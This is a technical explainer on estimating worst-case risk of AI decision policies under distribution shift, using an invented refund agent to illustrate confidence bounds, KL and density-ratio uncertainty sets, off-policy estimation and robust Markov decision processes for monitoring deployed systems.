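# Worst-case policy evaluation under distribution shift as a way to monitor deployed AI systems

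## What is worst-case policy evaluation, and what could it tell someone watching a deployed system?

Worst-case policy evaluation estimates how badly a decision-making system could perform if the conditions around it changed. The evaluator takes a system whose behaviour is fixed, specifies a range of possible changes in its surroundings, and computes the worst average performance the system would have anywhere in that range. Statisticians, operations researchers and specialists in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by trial, error and reward) have worked on versions of it.

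Worst-case policy evaluation bears on a practical problem for people who run AI systems, which is deciding when a test result no longer applies. A test result describes the test environment, and a deployed system's surroundings drift away from that environment, usually without warning. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses automated driving as an example. It treats the roads and weather in which a car earned its safety record as part of the safety claim, so any wider conclusion needs further evidence.

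A model's performance in deployment can differ greatly from its performance in testing. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) examined sensor systems in two mines. Testing on a random split, which shuffles one body of recordings and holds some back, overstated performance in deployment by as much as 0.41, and the ranking of models on that test did not predict their ranking underground. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) simulated the position of an analyst in 2015 who trains two models to predict whether a person uses healthcare. The two were almost equally accurate on fresh data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. The analyst could not have determined from the 2015 averages which model to prefer.

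### The refund agent and the basic terms

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer lets an AI agent decide refund requests. Before launch, staff reviewed 10,000 of the agent's decisions and found 200 (2%) wrong. The retailer will accept an error rate of at most 10%.

The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In practice, it consists of a language model together with its instructions and settings, and nobody wrote it down as a rule. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal definition, in which a policy assigns a probability to every available action for each observation. The same request can therefore get a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday without any change in the policy. The *environment* is everything outside the policy that determines its inputs and the results of its actions, which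 here means the customers, the order database, the couriers and the shop's returns rules.

*Loss* is a score from 0 (good) to 1 (bad) for one case, or for a whole episode if the task takes many steps. The refund agent's loss is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. *Risk* is the expected loss. The risk of a policy π in an environment e is $R_e(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_e[\text{loss}]$, which for the refund agent is the probability that a decision is wrong. Much of the literature uses rewards instead of losses and refers to a policy's value instead of its risk, which only reverses the scale. The 10,000 reviewed cases, whose outcomes are known, are the *reference data* from which all later calculations start.

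### Where a shift can enter

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the environment that produced the test data and the one in which the system now works. The most familiar kind is a change in the mix of cases. After Christmas, the refund agent sees many more unwanted gifts from people who have no order number. Its risk goes up because these harder requests are more common, even though it may handle each kind of request as well as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports measurements of such a shift in CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test mixture. When their share reached 30%, the precision of a policy that nobody had readjusted fell to 0.753, so about a quarter of the answers it let through were wrong.

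A shift may also affect only what the system observes. Suppose the retailer's new upload form compresses photographs so heavily that a cracked screen looks intact, though the customers and their broken phones haven't changed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, describe a similar medical case, in which a diagnostic model that relies on one blood test moves to a hospital whose doctors seldom order it. The worst case depends on what is allowed to change. When they searched for the worst change in all of a real model's input features together, the patients' ages shifted considerably, but the ages stayed the same when only the ordering of tests could vary.

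The results of an action can also change. A refusal used to close the case, but after the retailer changes its payment provider, a refused customer can dispute the charge in a minute, and the retailer pays a fee. A reviewer who looks at how cases ended would then mark more refusals as mistakes. The agent can cause changes too. If customers discover that a certain phrase gets claims approved, more of them will write it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI systems fail, notes that a policy can alter the situations it encounters even while the rules of its environment stay fixed.

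Finally, the standard for a good result may change. If the retailer cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, approving a return on day 20 becomes wrong, even though the request is word for word the same. This change is hard to detect from the inputs alone, because the new requests look just like the old ones.

The operator cares about a *harmful shift*, one that raises the policy's risk by more than a stated tolerance. If orders double in a new town but the agent does as well there as elsewhere, the shift is harmless. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this definition in its monitor, which tests whether the running risk has exceeded the baseline risk under normal conditions plus the tolerance. For the refund agent, the baseline is 2% and the limit is 10%, so the tolerance is eight percentage points.

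### Average risk, confidence bound, worst-case risk

People often confuse three numbers that measure different things. The 2% is the average risk across the specific 10,000 decisions in the reference data.

Those decisions are only a sample. Another 10,000 from the same weeks might have contained 186 errors or 214. A standard calculation accounts for this variation by giving a *confidence bound*. Here, we can be 95% confident that the agent's risk in the environment of the review is no higher than about 2.2%. If staff had checked only 500 decisions and found 10 wrong, the average would still be 2%, but the bound would be about 3.4%. With a million decisions and the same error rate, the bound would be about 2.02%, because more data removes this kind of uncertainty.

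*Worst-case risk* concerns a different kind of uncertainty, about how the environment will change. To compute it, the operator must first choose an *uncertainty set*, the collection of changed environments to guard against. Suppose the set contains every environment in which no kind of case, however finely sorted, is more than three times as common as in the reference data. The worst of these environments triples the share of the cases that the agent gets wrong, so a 2% error rate in the reference data gives a worst-case risk of 6%. Reviewing a million decisions and finding the same error rate would make this estimate more precise, but the worst-case risk would still be 6%. Only a better agent or a good reason to expect a milder change would lower it.

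Two common ways to test models, cross-validation and the bootstrap, can be mistaken for stress tests. Cross-validation splits one dataset in several ways and tests on each held-out part, while the bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the dataset. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that both methods assume training and test data share one distribution, so they fail to capture differences between environments. They help with the confidence bound but don't estimate worst-case performance.

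The 6% is conditional on the factor of three, which nobody can determine from the 10,000 cases, so it is not a forecast. Every uncertainty set also holds something fixed. Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its worst performance across environments, including some the analyst has never observed. They let the visible and hidden circumstances of a case vary between environments, but they keep the same rule for turning circumstances and actions into rewards. The retailer's new return window would fall outside such a set unless somebody had listed the window among the circumstances. Calculations that reweight old data can change how often events occur in the data, but they cannot cover events that never occurred there. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example that one cannot reconstruct the events of an intensive care unit from emergency department records. Similarly, if the retailer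 starts selling concert tickets, reweighting the data on returned shoes and phones will not yield a bound for tickets.

The problem is harder for open-ended conversation with a language model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs does not show that future conversations will follow it. Someone has to argue that the test cases are relevant to the intended use. A worst-case bound assumes only that future conversations follow some distribution within a specified set, rather than the same distribution as the test cases. This weaker assumption is easier to defend, but it still needs an argument.

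### What a monitor does

A monitor collects evidence about a working system, compares it with a limit, and raises an alarm when the evidence crosses that limit. For the refund agent, staff might apply the 10% limit directly by rechecking 200 decisions every week and alerting a manager whenever more than 20 are wrong. The number of errors has to be judged against the number of decisions checked. Lin and colleagues make the same point about crash reports for automated cars, where a raw count depends on both how the system behaved and how much it drove.

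This monitor will make mistakes. If the agent's true risk is 8%, which the operator accepts, chance alone will push the weekly count above 20 about one week in eight, causing a *false alarm*. If the true risk is 12%, the count will stay at 20 or below in more than one week in five, and the monitor will *miss* a harmful shift that week. It may well catch the shift the next week, but at 5,000 requests a week, a 12% risk means 600 wrong decisions for each week of *detection delay*. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. Checking more decisions reduces both but takes more staff time.

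Measured delays can be longer than the one in this invented example. *Available Guardrails* tested a monitor on shifts in which the right answers changed but the inputs did not, as with the return window. Within 2,000 probes, the monitor detected a shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time, too slowly to protect the users the system had already served. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), feedback on recent predictions is also delayed or incomplete in many fields, which leaves the operator unable to tell how well the model is doing now.

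Worst-case evaluation could help because an operator can do it before launch, whereas a monitor that counts errors can't detect a problem until errors occur. The operator can use the evaluation to calculate the *tolerated shift*, the largest shift at which worst-case risk stays within the acceptable limit. If the operator can then measure how far incoming requests have shifted, the tolerated shift provides a principled threshold for *closer oversight*, meaning any step that increases human or automated checking, from sampling more decisions to suspending the agent. With luck, this happens before many refunds have gone wrong.

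There seems to be demand for something like this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the US standards institute NIST held in 2025 with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. A tolerated shift might serve as such a threshold, but this is a suggestion that the workshops did not test.

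When the measured shift exceeds the tolerated one and sets off an alarm of this sort, the bound no longer rules out a risk above 10%, but the agent's actual risk may still be lower. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove the agent is safe, since a change in the return window leaves the requests looking the same. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating distribution monitoring as a trigger for reassessment, not as proof that the original guarantees still hold. That seems the right way to treat a worst-case alarm too.

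### Two lines of research

The worst-case half of the idea comes from operations research. In 1973 Allen Soyster published an early form of robust optimisation, which seeks plans that hold up under the least favourable values of uncertain data. Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and Laurent El Ghaoui developed it into a field in the late 1990s. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave the theory of robust Markov decision processes its modern form. These processes model step-by-step decisions in which the rule that leads from one situation to the next may be uncertain. Most of this work aimed to find good policies, and measuring how a given policy would fare came later. As late as 2021, Subbaswamy and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the accurate estimation of worst-case risk had received little attention. Reinforcement learning researchers also tended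 to judge agents by their average performance over many environment settings. This led Ruderman, Everett and colleagues to ask, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, whether agents with high averages still failed in particular settings.

Statistical monitoring began in factories. Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality for the Bell telephone system, drew the first control chart in 1924 to distinguish ordinary variation in a production line from signs that something had changed. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page added the cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to trigger an alarm. Statistical process control grew out of such charts and is used to detect changes that have already happened, while robust optimisation is used to plan for changes in advance. Researchers have since applied both approaches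 to machine-learning models, but combining them to monitor a general AI agent remains largely a proposal.

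## How is worst-case risk computed when each decision stands alone?

The refund agent handles one request at a time, and each decision later turns out to be right or wrong. If no decision affects the requests that follow, researchers call this setting a *contextual bandit*. The context is the request, and the bandit is a slot machine, whose player learns what the chosen lever pays but not what the others would have paid. The retailer's records likewise show the result of what the agent did, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Tasks in which one decision changes the next request require additional methods, but most of the ideas already appear in this simpler setting.

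### Using one policy's records to judge another

The gap matters when the policy being evaluated differs from the one that produced the records. Suppose the retailer has rewritten the agent's instructions and wants to estimate the new version's risk before switching to it. (All numbers for the refund agent are invented.) When a photograph was blurred, the old version decided at once 80% of the time and otherwise asked for a clearer picture. The new version would decide at once 40% of the time and otherwise ask. Among 100 logged requests with blurred photographs, the old version decided 80 at once and got 20 of them wrong. It asked for a clearer picture in the other 20 and got 2 wrong, so its error rate on these requests was 22%.

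*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one policy would perform from data gathered while another was acting. The basic tool is *importance weighting*, which weights each logged case by how often the new policy would take the logged action relative to the old one. The weight of action a in case x is $\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$, where π is the new policy and π₀ the old one. An immediate decision gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a request for a picture gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The new version's estimated risk is (20 × 0.5 + 2 × 3)/100, or 16%.

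This works only under two conditions. The records must include everything that influenced both the old policy's choice and the result (*unconfoundedness*). If the old version asked for pictures mainly when a customer's tone seemed suspicious, and nobody logged the tone, the 20 requests would not be comparable with the other 80. The old policy must also have tried every action often enough in every kind of case (*overlap*). If it had asked for a picture only 1% of the time, each such case would carry a weight of 60, and the estimate would depend on a handful of requests. Neither problem arises for the 10,000 reviewed decisions, because the policy under evaluation made them and every weight is 1.

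Weights can also correct for a change in the environment. If the retailer knew that the share of requests about unwanted gifts would double next month, it could count each gift request in the reference data twice and the others a little less. The weight is then the *density ratio*, which is how many times as likely a situation is in the new environment as in the reference one. However, Sutter, Krause and Kuhn point out in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* that the weighted estimate, though right on average, tends to vary a lot from sample to sample, and that it requires estimating the ratio for a distribution nobody knows yet.

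Worst-case evaluation does not require estimating the ratio. The evaluator sets a limit on the weights, then looks for the weights within that limit that give the highest risk.

### Two ways to limit the shift

Let L be the loss, E an average over the reference environment, and w the density ratio of a changed environment. The ratio is never negative and averages 1. The risk in the changed environment is E[wL], so the worst-case risk is the largest value of E[wL] that the limit on w permits.

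One common limit caps the ratio at w ≤ 1/s, and the factor of three used earlier is the case s = 1/3. Under this cap, any group of cases that makes up at least a share s of the traffic could become all of it. With s = 0.2, the factor is five and the worst environment contains only the worst fifth of the cases. For the refund agent, the worst 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions are the 200 wrong ones and 1,800 right ones, so an average risk of 2% becomes a worst-case risk of 10%.

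When losses take many values, a formula is more convenient than sorting. Pick any number b. Since w averages 1 and never exceeds 1/s,

$$E[wL] = b + E[w(L-b)] \le b + \frac{1}{s}\,E[(L-b)_+],$$

where $(L-b)_+$ is L − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Every choice of b therefore gives a valid ceiling on the risk, and the lowest of these ceilings equals the worst-case risk:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_b \left\{ b + \frac{E[(L-b)_+]}{s} \right\}.$$

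The b that gives the lowest upper bound is the smallest loss within the worst share s. For the refund agent that loss is 0, so the formula gives 0 + 0.02/0.2 = 10%. Choosing b = 0.1 would give 19%, which is a valid upper bound but higher than necessary. In financial risk management, the lowest bound is called conditional value at risk.

The other standard limit requires the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, to be at most some number ρ. The KL divergence is the average of log w over the changed environment, which equals E[w log w] over the reference environment. It is 0 when nothing has changed and grows as the environments differ more.

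To derive the worst case, choose a number a > 0 and imagine a tilted environment in which each case has a weight proportional to $e^{L/a}$, so that cases with high losses become more common. The divergence of any other environment from the tilted one cannot be negative. Writing that out and rearranging gives $E[wL] \le a \log E[e^{L/a}] + aD$, where D is the divergence from the reference environment. Since D is at most ρ,

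$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{a>0} \left\{ a \log E\!\left[e^{L/a}\right] + a\rho \right\}.$$

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) state this result for rewards instead of losses in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*. They also show that the tilted environment is the unique worst one whenever the best a is above 0.

For the refund agent with ρ = 0.084, the best a is about 0.59, so $e^{1/a}$ is about 5.44 and the average of $e^{L/a}$ is 0.98 + 0.02 × 5.44 = 1.089. Multiplying the logarithm of this average by a gives 0.05, and adding aρ, which is also 0.05, gives a worst-case risk of 10% again. In the worst-case environment, wrong decisions are five times as common as before and right ones are about 8% rarer. Other limits match up as follows.

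| Worst-case risk of an agent with 2% average risk | Share s | Divergence ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.33 | 0.027 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.084 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.298 |

Two limits that give the same worst-case risk for one agent can give very different risks for another. A much better agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions has a worst-case risk of 0.05% with s = 0.2, but nearly 2% with ρ = 0.084. The limit on an average lets a very rare event become almost 200 times as common if everything else hardly changes, whereas the cap holds every event to the same factor, here five. An operator who worries mainly about rare disasters should know which of these limits a bound uses.

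Both calculations only reweight cases that could already occur. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023) object that KL sets leave out environments with new kinds of case and ignore how similar cases are to one another. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far one would have to move cases to turn one distribution into the other, so a photograph slightly darker than any in the records counts as a small change. This method generally takes more computation, and someone must first define the distance between two cases, which is hard for something like a customer's letter.

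### Adding the sampling error

The 10% worst-case risk leaves out the sampling error in the 2% average risk, and the calculation with s = 0.2 multiplies that error by five. A cautious operator first puts a confidence bound on the average risk and then computes the worst case from that bound.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound that requires only independent cases with losses between 0 and 1. For 97.5% confidence, it adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/0.025)/(2n)}$ to the average loss, where n is the number of cases. Using 97.5% instead of 95% leaves half of a 5% error allowance for anything else that needs estimating. With 10,000 decisions, the addition is 1.36 percentage points, which raises the average from 2% to about 3.4%. Dividing by 0.2 gives a worst-case risk of about 17%, which exceeds the retailer's 10% limit. Without the addition, the agent met that limit exactly.

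Some of that margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality being crude. A bound designed for yes-or-no losses would give about 2.3%, for a worst case of 11.5%. More data would also shrink the margin. With a million decisions and the same error rate, even Hoeffding's bound gives a worst case of 10.7%. The choice of uncertainty set matters too. At 3.4%, the KL limit of 0.084 gives a worst case of about 13% instead of 17%, although the two limits give the same worst case at 2%.

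When the loss can take many values, the worst case depends on the upper end of its distribution, so bounding the average loss isn't enough. The operator can fix $b$ in advance, perhaps using a separate batch of data, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to $(L-b)_+$. Any fixed $b$ gives a valid upper bound, though a poor choice makes it looser.

### Worst cases from another policy's records

To estimate the rewritten agent's worst-case risk from the old agent's logs, the retailer has to correct for the change of policy and search over changes of environment at the same time. Blanchet and colleagues do this by replacing $E[e^{L/a}]$ in the KL formula with an importance-weighted average over the logs. They then find the best $a$ numerically, which is quick because $a$ is a single number and the curve has a single lowest value. They note that a rival estimator with the weight inside the exponential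 does not converge to the right answer, however much data it has.

They also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows that the worst-case estimate can break down without this step, even where plain importance weighting works well for ordinary averages. In the blurred-photograph example, suppose that by chance the old agent had asked for a picture in 16 of the 100 requests instead of 20. The weights would then sum to 90 and average 0.9. For large a, the formula without the division is close to a(log 0.9 + 0.084), or about −0.02a. This falls without limit as a grows, so the computed worst-case risk would be minus infinity.

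Blanchet and colleagues prove that their estimator's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the error. The proof requires a known logging policy, unconfoundedness, overlap and bounded rewards. It also requires every possible outcome to have a minimum probability in every case, whatever the action. The refund agent might fail that last condition, because a wrong decision is practically impossible for some simple requests. The estimator could still work, but the proof would not apply.

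The logging policy is often unknown. A company may have years of decisions by human staff and no record of how likely each decision was. A machine-learning model can estimate those probabilities, but such models usually converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and their errors carry over to the result. For ordinary averages, the standard remedy is *doubly robust* estimation, which adds a second model that predicts the loss and uses the weights only to correct that model's mistakes. The errors of the two models then enter mainly as a product, which is very small when both errors are moderately small.

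Kallus and colleagues extended this to the worst case. The second model must now predict $e^{L/a}$, but the best a isn't known beforehand, so in principle one would need a separate model for every possible a. They instead estimate a roughly from one part of the data and fit the models only at that value. The resulting risk estimate has a $1/\sqrt{n}$ error and the smallest variance achievable in large samples. The method needs overlap and the same minimum probability for every outcome. The product of the models' errors must also shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which holds if each error shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

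In a simulation with five actions, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than the simpler one in every setting, given enough data. With 10,000 or more cases and estimated logging probabilities, it did about as well as methods given the true ones. It could be less stable than the simpler estimator when there were few data, the logging policy was unknown and the allowed shift was large. An operator working from a few hundred reviewed cases could easily face those conditions.

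### Limiting what may change

The uncertainty sets so far let everything shift at once, including the mix of cases and the outcomes within each kind of case. With right-or-wrong losses, the worst environment makes wrong decisions more common, whatever kind of request they came from. Every agent with a 2% error rate therefore gets the same worst-case risk of 10%, whether its mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in one kind of request. The bound only rescales the average risk, so it does not show which agent is more robust.

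Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests lacked an order number, and the agent got 110 of those wrong (11%) and 90 of the other 9,000 wrong (1%). The worst-case risk then depends strongly on what the evaluator allows to change.

| What may change | Density ratio at most 5 | KL divergence at most 0.084 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 10% | 10% |
| Only the error rate within each kind of request | 10% | 9.1% |
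| Only the mix of the two kinds | 6% | 3.4% |

If only the mix can change, an agent with a 2% error rate on both kinds of request would have a worst-case risk of 2%, so the calculation now distinguishes between agents. The table also shows that most of the joint worst case comes from letting the outcomes change. If the retailer has good reason to think that only the mix will shift, the 10% figure is far too pessimistic.

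Subbaswamy and colleagues let the evaluator choose which variables may shift. Some variables keep their distribution, others may change their distribution conditional on the fixed ones, and the remaining variables depend on both as before. For the refund agent, the evaluator could fix the mix of products and let the presence of order numbers vary. Subbaswamy and colleagues then search for the worst share s within each group defined by the fixed variables. In the density-ratio formula, the expected loss for each kind of case replaces the individual loss, and b becomes a function of the fixed variables.

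Two models have to estimate these quantities, and a correction step removes most of the bias they introduce. The final error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if both models' errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. The estimator's variance grows as 1/s², so small shares need a lot of data. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that models that smooth their predictions may miss rare groups with high losses. The estimate would then be too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety bound.

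One test of the method used a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency department visits at one hospital, with 10,000 patients held out for the evaluation. Doctors there ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients, while doctors at a second hospital with a similar population ordered it for 23%. With demographics and disease status held fixed, the ordering rate in the worst-case group reached 23% at s = 0.39. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first, and its actual accuracy there roughly equaled the worst-case estimate for that s, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

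This is encouraging, since few worst-case bounds are tested against a real change of environment. But the test covered only one pair of hospitals in one health network, and the researchers chose s using the second hospital's known ordering rate, which an operator would not know in advance.

The sepsis study evaluated a prediction model, so it did not need to correct for another policy's actions. For contextual bandits, *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) combines importance weights for the change of policy with a density-ratio cap on chosen variables for the change of environment. The method assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the recorded variables and that no other variable in the data causes the ones that shift.

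*Factored DRO*, a 2022 NeurIPS paper by Mu, Chandak and colleagues on distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), sets separate KL limits for the mix of cases and for the outcomes. It applies the KL formula twice, first to find the worst expected outcome for each combination of case and action, and then to find the worst mix of cases given those outcomes. A single joint limit can't reproduce this because it restricts only the total divergence, which is the divergence of the mix plus the average divergence of the outcomes. In the worst environment, either part may take up the whole allowance.

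The error of Mu and colleagues' estimator shrinks as $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, slightly slower than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes a finite list of possible cases, each with a minimum probability, and a known reference mix. Requests written in free text don't fit that description. For such data, they offer a practical version that approximates the exponential from the first few moments of the reward, but it lacks the same guarantee.

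Their experiments concern choosing a policy. The joint approach does this badly with yes-or-no rewards because, as explained above, it tends to select the policy that was best on average anyway. Using data from a voter-turnout trial, they trained policies on one city and tested them on others, and the factored method did better than both the joint and the non-robust methods. In a simulation where the population hardly changed, however, it did worse than the non-robust policy.

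Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, argue that the worst case should cover only changes in the outcomes. The operator can see the new mix of requests as they arrive and correct for it with weights. That doesn't work for a change in what counts as a right decision, known as *concept drift*, so a worst-case assumption is most useful there. Their method keeps the mix of cases fixed and applies a KL limit to the outcomes separately for each case. Unlike the theory of Mu and colleagues, theirs covers cases described by continuous measurements.

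The best a now varies from case to case, so the method estimates it as a function and corrects the resulting bias. The error in the worst-case estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the error in this function shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the product of the errors in two other models, one for the logging policy and one for the expected outcome, shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The method still requires unconfoundedness, overlap and bounded rewards. It also requires that the worst possible outcome not already be too likely. With ρ = 0.084, the agent's error rate has to be below about 92% for every kind of request, because a shift within that limit could raise a higher rate to 100%.

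Wang and colleagues compared policies chosen by their method with policies chosen by an adapted version of the joint method. In a simulation with 19,500 cases and a KL limit of 0.1, the worst-case reward, which is the criterion their method optimises, was 0.168 for their policies and 0.062 for the others. On 100 randomly drifted test sets, the lowest average rewards were 0.217 and 0.202 respectively. This second gap is much smaller and probably closer to what an operator would notice.

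Narrower sets give a lower worst-case risk because they cover fewer changes. Suppose that approvals between day 15 and day 30 were wrong 1% of the time before the retailer shortened its return window and are always wrong now. For those requests the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. A limit of 0.084 on each kind of request allows their error rate to rise only to about 7%, so the new rule lies far outside the set. If such requests make up 1% of all traffic, the total divergence is only about 0.046, which is within a joint limit of 0.084. An operator who replaces a joint bound with a concept-drift bound to get a less pessimistic figure may therefore lose protection against the kind of sudden rule change that a monitor of incoming requests would also miss.

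## What changes when decisions follow one another?

The agent handles a refund request with one decision. Suppose the retailer also lets it settle claims for lost parcels, which take about 100 steps each. (The numbers for this task are invented, like the earlier ones.) The agent searches the courier's tracking system, writes to the customer, corrects an address and finally sends money or a new parcel. Each action affects what the agent faces next, so an evaluator can no longer treat the decisions as separate cases.

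### The Markov decision process

The standard model for such tasks is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the task is in some *state* s and the policy picks an action a. The step incurs a loss ℓ(s, a) between 0 and 1, and a *transition rule* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The state of a parcel claim therefore has to include anything that matters later, such as whether a replacement has already gone out.

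A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later losses count less by giving a loss t steps from now the weight γ^t. We can also read γ as the probability that the task continues after each step, so γ = 0.99 describes tasks that last 100 steps on average. The *value function* V(s) is the expected total of discounted losses from state s onwards. If every step had a loss of 1, the total would be 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. The risk of the policy in a long task is the expected total multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it back on a scale from 0 to 1.

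### Why small shifts grow

Suppose each step of a claim has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the claim, such as a payment to the wrong account. Over 100 steps, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, just within the retailer's 10% limit. If a change in the environment makes such a mistake ten times as likely at every step, the chance of failure rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, although someone checking single steps would still find 99% of them in order.

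Limiting the shift at each step can give a very different worst case from limiting it over a whole episode. An episode's density ratio is the product of the ratios of its steps. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) sets this out for differences in both transition rules and policies. If the ratio can reach 1.05 at each step, it can reach 1.05^100, or about 131, over a 100-step episode. An evaluator who treated the episode as a single case and capped its ratio at 131 would get a worst-case risk of 100%, which is too loose to be useful. But if each step is only 1.05 times as likely to fail, the failure rate per episode rises from 9.5% to 10.0%.

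A general inequality shows what drives the growth. Let U be the new transition rule, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between U and P for any state and action. This distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two rules give to any set of next states. Now replace P by U one step at a time, starting with the first step. Each replacement changes the expected value of the next state by at most δ times the range of V, and discounting multiplies the successive changes by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These factors add up to γ/(1 − γ), so

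$$|V_U(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,(\max V - \min V).$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, the first factor is 99. If V ranges from 0 to 100, the bound is 99 × 0.01 × 100 = 99 out of a possible 100. The bound is almost vacuous, although the two environments differ by only 1% per step.

An evaluator can hope to improve on the range of V, because it measures how long the effects of a bad state last. Suppose the agent never makes mistakes in the reference environment, but in the new one each step has a 1% chance of leading to a bad state with a loss of 1. If the bad state is permanent, the total loss rises from 0 to about 50. (The inequality gives 99 because it counts the full damage again at every step, even after the task has gone wrong.) If the agent can leave the bad state after one step, V ranges only from 0 to 1, and the total loss rises by 0.99, the most the inequality allows.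 The same 1% shift is therefore about fifty times as harmful when mistakes are permanent. This suggests that letting staff reverse payments could reduce the worst-case loss more than making the agent slightly more accurate.

### An adversary with limits

The evaluator can get a tighter bound than the general inequality gives by searching directly for the worst transition rule. In a *robust Markov decision process*, an imaginary adversary picks the transition rule from an uncertainty set to maximize the policy's losses. The theory from 2005 mostly assumed that the reference rule was known. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the worst case from recorded transitions. The paper uses rewards between 0 and 1, so each loss below is 1 minus the paper's reward.

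Their adversary may multiply or divide the probability of any next state by a factor of up to Λ:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{U(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,a)} \le \Lambda.$$

The evaluator chooses Λ, which can differ for each state and action. Λ = 1 means no shift. If Λ is finite, the shift cannot make a possible event impossible or an impossible event possible.

Let Q(s, a) be the worst-case total loss after action a in state s, and let V(s′) now be the average of Q over the actions the policy might take in s′. The worst case satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the total from one state through the totals from the states that can follow:

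$$Q(s,a) = \ell(s,a) + \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,E[V(s')] + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) T[V(s')]\right].$$

Here E is the ordinary expectation under the reference rule, and T is the mean over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of next states, the same kind of tail average as for single decisions. The two terms follow from the lower and upper limits on each next state's probability. Every next state must keep at least 1/Λ of its old probability, which gives the E term. The adversary uses the remaining probability to raise the worst next states to the upper limit, Λ times their old probability. There is exactly enough to do this for the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of next states, which gives the T term.

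We can check this on one step with Λ = 2, a 2% chance of failure, and a loss of 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The ordinary expectation is 2%. The worst third of outcomes contains all the failures, so its mean is 0.02 × 3 = 6%. Half of 2% plus half of 6% is 4%, which is double the original rate, the most a cap of 2 allows. The lower limit has an effect only when failures are common. If half of all steps failed, a cap of 2 alone would allow a failure rate of 100%. The lower limit requires successes to keep at least half their probability, so the formula gives 75%.

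For the parcel claims, Λ = 2 doubles the failure rate of each step to 0.2%, and the worst-case risk per claim is about 18%. That bound is *sharp*, meaning some environment in the set has this risk, so no lower number would be valid. Bennett and colleagues prove that their equation gives the sharp bound for any number of actions. They note that an earlier approach, which limited the effect of hidden factors on the logged actions, gave looser bounds when there were more than two actions.

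### Estimating the worst case from records

The retailer doesn't know P, but it has records of transitions, each with a state, an action, a loss and the next state. For single decisions, the agent's own records were the easy case because every importance weight was 1. They are no longer easy to use when decisions follow one another, because the worst environment takes the same policy into states that it rarely reached before, and the evaluator has to learn about those states from few records. If only 3 of 1,000 recorded claims reached the point where the courier denied having had the parcel, the worst-case estimate might depend largely on those three.

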